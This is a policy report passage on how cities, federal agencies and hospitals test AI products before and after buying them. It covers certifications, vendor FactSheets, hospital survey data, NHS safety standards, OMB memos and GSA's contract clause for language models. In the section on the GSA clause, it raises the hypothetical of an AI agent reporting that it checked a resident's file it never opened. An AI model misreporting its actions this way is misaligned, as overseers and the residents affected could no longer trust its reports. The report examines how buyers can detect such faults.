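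The investigations that took place did find problems. In 2019, Ratwani's team published an analysis of more than 350 reports of products that seemed to violate the programme's rules. Fierce Healthcare reported that 275 products, nearly 4 percent of all those ONC had certified, had an issue that could harm patients. According to Health Data Management's *ONC data shows potential link between EHRs and patient harm*, the share was 39.5 percent of the products that had come under surveillance. The true share among all certified products probably lies between these figures, because nobody had investigated most products and complaints tend to concern the worse ones. An estimated 786 hospitals and 37,365 individual providers may have used the affected products, though the researchers did not know whether any patient had been harmed.

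### The end of the disclosure rule for AI

Since January 2025, certification has also covered AI tools inside record systems. A vendor that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has to give users 31 facts about it, known as "source attributes" or a "model card". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how the vendor validated it, and how well it performs. The vendor also has to manage the tool's risks. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, so these disclosures help buyers design their own tests but don't replace those tests. For example, a hospital considering Epic's sepsis model would want to know how Epic had defined sepsis.

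In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove both requirements. Vendors had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC added that it had no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a single attribute, or that the disclosures had led anyone to withdraw a bad algorithm or test an algorithm on local data. It had estimated that better choices of sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that such benefits were not appearing. Vendors also complained that the rule did not apply to technology companies selling similar AI tools outside the programme.

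The lack of evidence weakens the case for disclosure, but it doesn't show that nobody used the information. The rule had been in force for less than a year, and hospitals seldom publish the reasoning behind their purchases. The evidence about busy clinicians came from the companies that had to comply. Some public commenters, according to Nonalgorithmic, also objected that it concerned the wrong readers, because the information was mainly for the staff who choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software. A large majority of the comments on this part of the proposal opposed it.

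ONC removed the requirements anyway. The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC kept its basic usability requirements, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, although Drummond Group had warned in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* that the usability-testing criterion might also be removed.

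From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. Many of these tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's medical device reviews. The certificate will still exist, but buyers will learn less from it about any AI in the product than they did in 2025.

### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

Nearly every vendor of record systems needed a certificate, but where certification is optional, the vendors who most want a certificate may be the ones who least deserve it. Benjamin Edelman found this pattern among websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). He looked at sites that displayed a privacy seal sold by the company TRUSTe, and checked them against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems. About 5.4 percent of the sites with a seal were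 untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the other popular sites in his sample.

Edelman attributed the result to how little TRUSTe did to verify applicants. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains much more. An honest but weak test can produce the same result. Suppose, as a simplified example, that 100 of 1,000 vendors sell a product with a serious fault. Of these, 80 percent apply for a seal, compared with 40 percent of the other vendors. The certifier passes every sound product and catches 40 percent of the faulty ones that apply. The seal then goes to 360 sound products and 48 faulty ones.

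Nearly 12 percent of the products with the seal are faulty, compared with about 9 percent of those without it. A buyer who used the seal as a guide would be more likely to get a faulty product than one who ignored it, even though the certifier had rejected 32 faulty products and no sound ones. The certifier would need to catch more than half of the faulty products submitted to it before products with the seal were less likely to be faulty than those without it.

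SiteAdvisor's ratings covered more than privacy, so a site could keep its privacy promises and still be rated untrustworthy. But consumers may well have read TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of honesty, and a buyer can make the same mistake with a security certificate for an AI product. TRUSTe also failed to keep up its checks after certification. In 2014 it settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that it had skipped annual reviews of certified sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

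### Auditors who did not depend on the companies they checked

An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, shows that third-party checks can work much better. Factories there had to have their emissions audited every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories.

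For that half, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Under the new one, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

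The reforms came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But the standard and the measuring equipment stayed the same, which means the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine frontier developers. If each developer chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's before the reforms.

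Smoke is easier to check than a chatbot because a second inspector using the same instrument should get about the same reading. Repeating a check on an AI model would require an agreed way to grade its answers and enough questions to distinguish an auditor's error from normal variation in the model's answers.

### What AI buyers are offered

A city buying a benefits assistant is likely to see four names in vendors' sales material and procurement guides. They are useful for different things, and one is not a certificate.

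| Document | What it covers | Does anyone test the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An independent accountant's examination of a vendor's controls, mainly over security | Not normally |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's system for managing AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | The certifier does not, but the organisation needs its own process for testing |
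| FedRAMP authorisation | The security of a cloud service that US federal agencies use | Not normally |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | The steps a public body should follow when it buys AI | Only if the buyer arranges it |

SOC 2 reports follow criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might check that former employees lose access to customer data.

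Processing integrity sounds closest to what the city wants, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. But the auditor would normally examine the controls the vendor has described, not mark a sample of answers about rent support. The vendor chooses and pays the auditor and helps decide which services the report covers. The city should therefore check that the report covers the assistant, and read the list of exceptions, where the auditor records controls that failed.

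ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, deals with AI directly. It requires an organisation to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them, and keep improving how it manages them. Certifiers usually return every year and renew the certificate every three years. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two certified vendors could sell assistants of very different quality. A vendor could also measure a high error rate, record it properly, and decide the risk was acceptable.

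FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, has stronger checks after approval than the other schemes. Assessors test a service against detailed security controls, including by trying to break in, and the vendor must then keep reporting weaknesses and repairs. Many agencies can reuse one assessment, which is what supporters of shared testing want. But the assessment is about whether outsiders can get at the government's data, so a service could pass it and still give half the residents who use it the wrong date for reapplying.

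IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard for the purchasing process, comes closest to the buyer's own test. It runs from defining the problem through evaluating vendors and their products to monitoring the contract. A city can use it to decide what to test, but the standard doesn't establish whether a given assistant is accurate enough, so a vendor that cites it has given no evidence about its product.

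New York's chatbot could have come with all of these certificates and still wrongly told landlords they could turn away tenants with rent vouchers. Certificates are more useful for matters the city can't test from outside, such as who has access to the vendor's servers. Local governments that rely on them for more than this are not checking their chatbots' answers.

A certificate for the answers themselves would need a large pool of secret questions, an assessor that the vendor did not choose, and unannounced repeat tests. Even then, each city would have to test its local rules and settings.

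## Whether buyers have the information and staff to test

A city that can't rely on certificates has to judge a benefits assistant for itself. It needs information about the product, much of which only the vendor has, and staff who can design a test and understand the results. Studies of American cities, federal agencies and hospitals suggest that many buyers are short of both. Buyers in England's health service must check software, but most of the software in use there has no record of this check.

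### What vendors tell buyers

The easiest way to learn about a product is to ask the vendor. The GovAI Coalition, the group of state and local governments that pools information from vendors, wrote a standard form for this, the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the data the system learned from and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used it. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms, and a vendor has to fill one in to join.

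In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information). Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring 3. On training data, 22 forms scored 1. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a way of measuring performance.

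The numbers vendors did give were hard to use. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. If the test had 50 questions, the true accuracy on questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. With 1,000 questions, the range would narrow to about 88 to 92 percent, but the questions might still be easier than the ones residents ask. No vendor used a public test dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products' figures. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time.

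Vendors said they held back information because they expect anything they write to a government to become public under records laws. One worried that it "could get right into your competitor's hands", and another described its methods as its edge over other companies. The public registry also makes the form an advertisement, and one small vendor wanted as many people as possible to see it. Many vendors build on another company's model and can't find out what data that company used. They have good reason to leave a question about training data blank, but they can still measure how well their finished product works.

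Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation with vendors. For example, when one vendor wrote that it managed bias through a "mandatory human review process", a city could ask who the reviewers are, how many answers they see, and how often they reject one. An agency employee recalled a vendor that answered as best it could because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a trap. The researchers advise governments to combine the form with audits, trials and tests of the system. The coalition's own review mostly checks that the form is complete, and the researchers advise it not to base a quality certificate on vendors' answers alone.

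The 39 forms came from vendors that had chosen to deal with a responsible-AI coalition, so other vendors may disclose even less. But some vendors may tell customers privately what they would not put in a public registry.

A missing accuracy figure matters less if the city can test the assistant itself. The city would learn more about the assistant's accuracy by asking it 500 of its own questions than from any vendor's percentage, but it needs staff who can write the questions and mark the answers.

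### Expertise in cities and federal agencies

Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not develop AI themselves. Some knew which questions to ask vendors but not how to interpret the answers. A privacy specialist in a large city described asking for a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, without knowing what value would be good enough. She and others wanted clear thresholds, but the groups that write procurement guidance have deliberately left those to each city. Vendors also refused requests for information, often by claiming it was their intellectual property. In three interviews, employees said vendors had refused to break down accuracy by demographic group, which a city would need to check whether an assistant serves some residents worse than others.

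City employees disagreed about who should do the testing. Four of the 19 had evaluated products on their own. One worked for a city that had bought a gunshot detection system. The vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on measuring performance, so her department devised its own measures. Seven others thought monitoring and audits were the vendor's job. Johnson and colleagues would rather give most of this work to government staff, who know better what residents need. Vendors also have little reason to publish bad results.

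Experts can't test purchases they never see. Cities exempt small purchases from formal review partly to save effort for the risky ones, and a procurement director explained that they define risk by price. That rule works poorly for AI because free tools can also be risky. One city's free transcription tool could have passed confidential conversations to its vendor, and the software company Palantir gave New Orleans a predictive policing system as a gift. One city sends even donations through central review. In another, technology staff often found out about cheap tools only after someone had bought them. These two cities differ in their purchasing rules, which a city can change without hiring anyone.

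Employees of smaller cities were more likely to feel that they were falling behind. Federal agencies have far more money, but GAO found similar shortages there. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed (GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Commerce) said that limited access to experts such as data scientists made it harder to buy AI. VA staff who were buying a system to help assess benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor. A cybersecurity team at Homeland Security reported delays because it lacked specialists. Officials at all five agencies also had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after awarding a contract, although OMB's guidance encourages testing at both stages.

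An agency can make up for some missing expertise by learning from earlier purchases, but the four agencies whose purchases GAO reviewed did not systematically collect such lessons, and their policies did not require them to. The VA, for example, tried a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the tool in January 2023, before full use, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. This lesson would have been useful for the VA's several other purchases of AI for suicide prevention, but the officials responsible did not document it.

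Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency noticed that a model for spotting disaster damage in aerial images struggled to distinguish types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract. The agency then extended its use of the vendor by 12 months, and it had retired the system by February 2026.

GAO chose the 13 acquisitions it reviewed for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common these problems are across the government. Commerce contributed interviews but none of the 13 acquisitions. GAO also found better practice at Maven, the military programme for analysing imagery, which put together teams that included computer scientists and testing officials. All four agencies agreed to start requiring staff to collect lessons.

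### How many hospitals check their AI tools

Few data exist on how many buyers test AI models, but US hospitals have reported on their testing in a national survey. Paige Nong and her colleagues analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals for 2023. About 65 percent used predictive models, mostly to forecast how patients' health would develop, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of the hospitals with such models, 61 percent had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own health system and 44 percent had checked for bias, Healthcare Innovation reports. A model is biased if, for example, it raises more false alarms for one group of patients than for another.

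Hospitals were more likely to check models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems, or had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that used a model from their record-system vendor knew less about how it worked and were less likely to test it.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report on the next year's survey. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 to 71 percent, and for bias from 44 to 57 percent. The averages conceal large differences:

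| Hospitals that checked all or most of their models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users of predictive AI | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |

The gap between system members and independent hospitals grew in a single year. For accuracy, it rose from 22 to 35 percentage points, because system members improved while independent hospitals fell from 44 to 41 percent. Money probably explains part of the gap, and the wording of the question may explain another part, since it let a hospital count checks on data from its whole health system. A central team can test a model once for twenty hospitals, and an independent hospital has no such team. But hospitals in the same group, with the same software, scored very differently on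 the Leapfrog drug-order test, so a system-level check may miss faults at a particular hospital.

Even 71 percent probably overstates how many hospitals run anything like an acceptance test. The question did not specify when the check had to take place or whether it needed a pass mark, so a review two years after launch would count. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those invited responded, and 15 percent said they did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy.

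The same survey suggests that the most careful hospitals were not the first to adopt language models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5 percent of hospitals already used generative AI in their record systems in 2024, and another 24.7 percent planned to within a year. It compares adoption with whether hospitals checked their predictive models locally for accuracy, for bias, and after launch. Among hospitals that did only one of these checks for most of their predictive models, 61 percent already used generative AI, compared with 40 percent of those that did all three. Another 40 percent of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year. The survey did not cover whether hospitals had tested their generative tools.

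### England's compulsory check

A legal duty might push buyers to find the staff. In England, the DCB0160 standard requires each National Health Service (NHS) organisation to assess the clinical safety of software in the setting where the organisation will use it. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to assess the product. The manufacturer can reuse its assessment for every customer, but each buyer has to do its own.

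A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician with training in digital safety, works out how the software could harm patients and what would reduce the danger. This work produces a safety case, which *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The evidence can include test results, design documents and hazard analyses. DCB0160 therefore covers more than an acceptance test, though a buyer could comply with only a little testing.

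Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to find out how many NHS organisations complied with these standards. Of the 239 they contacted, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Full answers about safety cases covered 8,536 deployments, of which 70 percent had neither the manufacturer's assessment nor the buyer's. In a slightly larger set, 17 percent had both. Buyers had done their own compulsory assessment for only about 22 percent of deployments.

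A missing document does not prove that nobody tested the software, and some of the systems had been running for many years. Oskrochi and colleagues also had no data on how dangerous each product was. Organisations interpreted the rule differently, with hospital and other provider trusts reporting between three and 1,115 products. But the documents that did exist may have been of little use. The researchers knew of safety cases that were barely altered templates, or that one organisation had copied from another without adapting them. Digital Health (2025), presenting a survey by a council of clinical safety officers, warns that a lack of money and time can lead to a "tick-box" approach.

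Many clinicians did not know that the duty existed, which became clear when NHS England sent out a letter about AI tools that listen to consultations (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025, *The NHS's digital blind spot*). Trusts were also short of staff. In a follow-up study, which BMJ Group announced in August 2026, NHS trusts reported an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers for about 107 deployments. That leaves each officer with roughly 80 products and less than three working days a year for each. The actual time per product is probably lower, since most officers do this work alongside another job.

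No central body in England routinely monitors or enforces compliance. England's experience therefore shows that a duty alone is not enough, but it can't confirm or refute the argument that agencies would hire evaluators if someone enforced their existing duties. Thirteen organisations did report full compliance, including one with 50 products, so the standard can be met.

US hospitals, which have no equivalent duty in these surveys, reported much higher rates of checking. This is weak evidence for voluntary testing because the US figures are self-reported and cover predictive models, while the English figures are counts of documents for every kind of health software.

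### Templates, AI graders and outside testers

Buyers might not need many experts of their own if they could share templates, use AI to do the testing, or pay someone else to test. The evidence for templates is mixed. The FactSheet gave hundreds of public bodies better questions, but the answers often remained poor. Contract templates have no effect on tools that a city gets for free or through another government's contract, because the city usually doesn't negotiate the terms. In England, copying a safety case saved work by skipping the local assessment that was its purpose.

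A shared template works better if it contains the test itself, as Leapfrog's does. If the GovAI Coalition circulated test questions and instructions for marking the answers, a city would learn how its own assistant performed even if the vendor left half the FactSheet blank.

Using a language model to mark the answers would reduce the work for staff, although none of these studies measured whether it makes buyers' tests cheaper or better. If a model marked 3,000 answers and staff checked a random 300, they would need about ten hours instead of 100. But if the assistant makes one serious error in 1,000 answers, there is a 74 percent chance that those 300 contain none, so the check would reveal little about whether the marking model misses serious errors. To find that out, the city would have to plant known errors among the answers, and it would still need someone who knows the benefits rules.

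More evidence supports using outside testers. GSA runs reliability tests on AI products before it awards multi-year contracts for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to several generative models. Agencies with no data scientists can benefit from those results. The high rates of checking in hospital systems are also consistent with a central team helping, although the surveys can't separate the team's effect from that of money. Employees in the cities that Johnson and colleagues visited wanted a third party to vet products for them. An outside tester could sign a confidentiality agreement, which might persuade vendors to share details they keep out of public forms.

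Central testing still leaves some work for the buyer. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that even a general-purpose model needs evaluation where people will use it, because patients, data and ideas of what counts as a benefit vary from place to place. It cites Epic's sepsis model as an example. The researchers behind the NHS studies likewise propose assessing each product centrally and managing its risks locally.

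For the benefits assistant, a hired tester could run the shared questions, and the city's benefits staff could add fifty about local rules. Writing those fifty would take about 17 hours, at 20 minutes each. The city would also have to decide how many families may get a wrong answer before it rejects the product, which no tester can decide for it. The privacy specialist faced the same kind of decision when a vendor told her its R-squared.

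## What public procurement rules let buyers test

A city with enough staff to test a benefits assistant may still have a contract that forbids testing. The law school that Ho and colleagues describe came close to signing such a contract. Procurement rules can prevent this by giving the buyer a right to test, though the buyer may never use it. They can also require the buyer to test, but the vendor may not cooperate. Some rules do neither and only require the buyer to collect documents, such as the vendor's account of its own tests.

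The US federal government has rules of all three kinds. Three OMB memos set requirements for agencies, and a GSA contract clause specifies what vendors must allow.

### The duty to test high-impact AI

OMB's memo M-25-21 (April 2025) covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI, meaning systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. Before an agency uses such a system, it has to test how the system is likely to perform in practice and plan how to reduce the risks. It also has to write an assessment of the system's purpose, expected benefits, data and possible harms, and have someone independent review that assessment. Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it.

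If an agency has no access to a vendor's code, model or data, M-25-21 still requires it to test the system in another way. The agency can send the system questions and examine the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. Most buyers of frontier models could use the first method through a paid interface. The second is weaker because the vendor sees the test data and runs the test itself.

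The memo lets the agency choose the size of the test and the pass mark, so an agency could test its system with 20 questions or with 3,000. If it asked 20 and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. A small, temporary pilot can also be exempt if the agency's chief AI officer tracks it and certain other conditions are met. The pilot exemption makes some sense, since a pilot is itself a way to learn how a system performs, but it means members of the public may use a system before anyone has tested it.

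The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Agencies report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them.

The definition of high-impact AI may exempt more systems from testing than the waivers do. If a federal agency buys the benefits assistant to decide who qualifies for a payment, it has to test it. If the assistant only explains the rules to the public, the agency could reasonably conclude that no official decision is based on its answers, and so that testing isn't required. But a family that doesn't apply because of a wrong answer loses the same money as one that the agency wrongly turns down.

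Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices for high-impact systems, and were supposed to stop using any system that still didn't meet them. There is some reason to doubt that every agency complied, because officials told GAO they had trouble with testing, and Ho and colleagues found gaps in Homeland Security's evaluation plan.

Counting waivers is a poor way to measure compliance because an agency doesn't need a waiver for a use it hasn't classified as high-impact. A low count could mean that agencies test everything they should, or that they rarely classify uses as high-impact. To judge compliance, an outsider would need to see the tests, or at least how many questions each agency asked and how many answers were wrong.

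### Tests before the contract

M-25-22, which OMB issued the same day, covers how agencies buy AI and encourages them to test competing products before awarding a contract, using data the vendors cannot see. This is the best time for a buyer to find a fault, because it can still choose another product without ending a contract or moving its data. Hidden data also prevents the kind of shortcut the government alleged against eClinicalWorks.

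The memo also tells agencies to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate a system after the award. The contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, which should also stop vendors from training on an agency's test questions.

OMB's memo M-25-22 exempts national security systems and common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. Without the second exemption, an agency might have to run a formal AI evaluation every time it bought software with a spelling checker. But developers now build general-purpose models into the same office software, and staff can use them to summarise case files or draft letters to the public. An agency could get a powerful model through a purchase that the memo doesn't cover.

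The memo applies mainly to purchases that agencies put out to tender from about October 2025. It took effect slowly because many agencies were already committed to multi-year contracts.

### A duty to collect documents

Memo M-26-04, from December 2025, concerns political bias in large language models. It explains how agencies should apply a July 2025 executive order requiring them to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must get documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a summary of how the developer built and tested the model. Users must also have a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail, such as the results of the developer's own tests for bias.

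Merve Hickok, an AI policy specialist, has criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. Vendors often left their performance results out of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets, which supports her criticism. A large developer can run far more tests than an agency can, so its results may still be worth reading. But an agency that sees only the results cannot tell whether the developer chose easy questions or left out the tests that went badly.

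### GSA's contract clause

None of the three memos binds a vendor directly. An agency has to turn them into contract terms, and it may lack the time or bargaining power to do so. GSA has written standard terms for large language models in clause GSAR 552.239-7001. It published a first draft in March 2026, a second in June, and the final text at the end of September.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its published regulations before it formally amends them. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause is effectively policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, could use it immediately and had to use it in new contracts from 19 October. GSA planned to add it to its main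 price-list contracts in an update on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

GSA's clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It expressly includes document and productivity tools that use a language model. A word processor with a built-in AI assistant might therefore be exempt from M-25-22 but still come under the clause.

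The clause does not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its own internal systems, or if the government neither requires nor uses the model and puts no data through it. For example, the vendor of GSA's building-maintenance software added a chatbot that nobody had asked for. The clause would not apply if staff ignored the chatbot and it processed none of their data, but it probably would if they started asking it about their buildings.

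GSA changed the clause considerably between the first draft and the final text:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI capabilities in general | Large language models that process government data | Products the government buys in which a language model is a material feature |
| Government tests | Unannounced, with the government's own benchmarks | Unannounced, with the government's own benchmarks | Automated tests of the system as deployed, with the contractor's help |
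| Suspension of use | Allowed | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Political bias | "Unbiased AI principles", with diversity, equity and inclusion named as an example of dogma | The same principles, without the example | Most references to the principles removed, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

### What the government may test

Under the final clause, the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factor it chooses. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users. The contractor has to make "best efforts" to provide the tools and interfaces for doing so.

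This matters because the same model can behave very differently in another set-up, as Srinivasan and colleagues found when they compared single agents with teams. A vendor could otherwise give the government a separate copy to test, without the documents, filters and instructions that government staff would use. Zava, a consultant who writes about technology management, advises buyers to try the testing route during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy would show little about the real service.

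The duty to help also makes large tests practical. Many workplace assistants are available only through a chat window, and if an employee took one minute to enter each question and save the answer, 3,000 questions would take 50 hours. A programming interface would save that time. But the contractor only has to make its "best efforts", and one that resells another company's model may be unable to open up the parts that the other company controls.

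An agency may need to see more than an AI agent's final answer, because an agent could, for example, report checking a resident's file that it never opened. According to Zava, the clause entitles the government to a summary of the steps the system recorded, including which sources it retrieved and which model handled each request. The summary covers only recorded actions, and the clause states that it is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It can therefore help an agency find out what an agent did, but not reliably why.

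The clause also partly protects the tests themselves. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft defines government data to include everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates in reply, which would cover an agency's test questions. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including backups and copies in temporary storage, and document the deletion. The agency still can't easily check that the contractor has kept no copy.

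The clause also overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button, as Wiley's alert notes. The government could therefore run its assessments even if the vendor's terms banned testing, as the law school's draft licence does.

Finally, the government may suspend its use of the model at any time. The June draft let it suspend use until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, which implied that there had to be a problem first. The final wording has no such condition, so an agency that finds a dangerous fault can stop using the system at once, before the cause is settled. Suspending use does not end the contract. If the government does end it, the clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of decommissioning the system at 25 percent of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

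### What vendors objected to

In its notice of the June draft, GSA said it was asking for comments before acting because the issue was complex. The draft received more than 75 comments, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it.

Many of the objections were about which products the clause would cover. The June draft applied to data "processed by" a language model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, called this phrase ambiguous in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Ordinary software now often contains a language model, so a vendor could have struggled to tell whether its product was covered. BSA, a software industry group, wanted a wider exception for commercial products and warned that the clause would limit the government's access to cutting-edge AI. The Association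 for Competitive Technology (2026), another trade group, wanted the requirements to depend on the level of risk.

GSA partly accepted these arguments. The final clause excludes AI that contractors use only for their own work, and it applies only if the language model is a material feature of the product. But GSA did not exempt office software, although M-25-22 might have led vendors to hope it would. That was probably the right choice for a clause about testing, because an agency's staff may use an assistant in their word processor every day, and it can make the same mistakes as a separate chatbot.

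Vendors also objected to obligations that would extend to the companies that supply a product's components. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, said that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could not realistically comply. A contractor may use such a model without dealing with its developer. Nvidia argued that the obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who made the model, and the final clause does bind only subcontractors that handle government data.

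GSA went less far on the origin and foreign control of models. Contractors don't have to pass those requirements on to the makers of fully open models, whose code and training data are public as well as their weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, for which only the weights are public. An agency can examine a model more closely if it can run the model on its own machines, so if the paperwork leads contractors to avoid open-weight models, agencies will have fewer models they can test this way.

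The sharpest dispute was about political bias. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies concerned about the June draft, and its "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main complaints, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause mostly drops these principles. Instead, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete.

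In "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes. She thought they showed that the original requirement was unworkable, both technically and as a contract term. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that it could become a way to refuse vendors whose models produce content that officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left less room for political pressure, but that an agency could still try to use it to apply such pressure.

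An acceptance test is better when its questions are secret and its criteria are clear. The June draft let the government run tests without warning and with its own benchmarks, as the law firm Jenner & Block notes. But a vendor can't build a product to meet a standard it doesn't know, and an agency that chooses its standard after seeing the results can pass or fail whichever vendor it likes. The final clause lets the government test for "other factors" of its own choosing and sets no pass mark, so an agency that wants a fair test has to publish those factors and the pass mark in its request for bids.

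Responding to critics in general terms, a GSA spokesperson said the agency had revised the clause to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens", clarify contractors' obligations, and make it more workable for commercial products. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, acknowledged many improvements but said some parts could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. If that happens, agencies will have fewer products to choose from, despite their stronger rights to test them.

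### FEMA and contracts already signed

The clause gives the government the right to test but does not require any agency to do so. It also comes too late for many purchases. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ordered a planning tool through an existing contract and had no way to require tests from the vendor after the award.

FEMA could presumably still have asked the system its own questions, but it had no way to make the vendor do the testing, which matters to an agency with few testing specialists. It would have been easy to write a test into the original contract if anyone had known that FEMA would use the contract for generative AI. But agencies sign broad contracts so that they can order things later without another competition, and the people who negotiate the terms may not know what those things will be.

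The new rules would only partly solve this problem. M-25-21 would require FEMA to test the tool if it was high-impact, but a tool that helps people draft a plan may not qualify, and the memo doesn't require the vendor to help with the testing. M-25-22 applies mainly to new purchases. GSA's clause covers contracts that GSA awards, including the government-wide ones that other agencies order from, so it would not automatically apply to a contract that FEMA or its parent department had signed.

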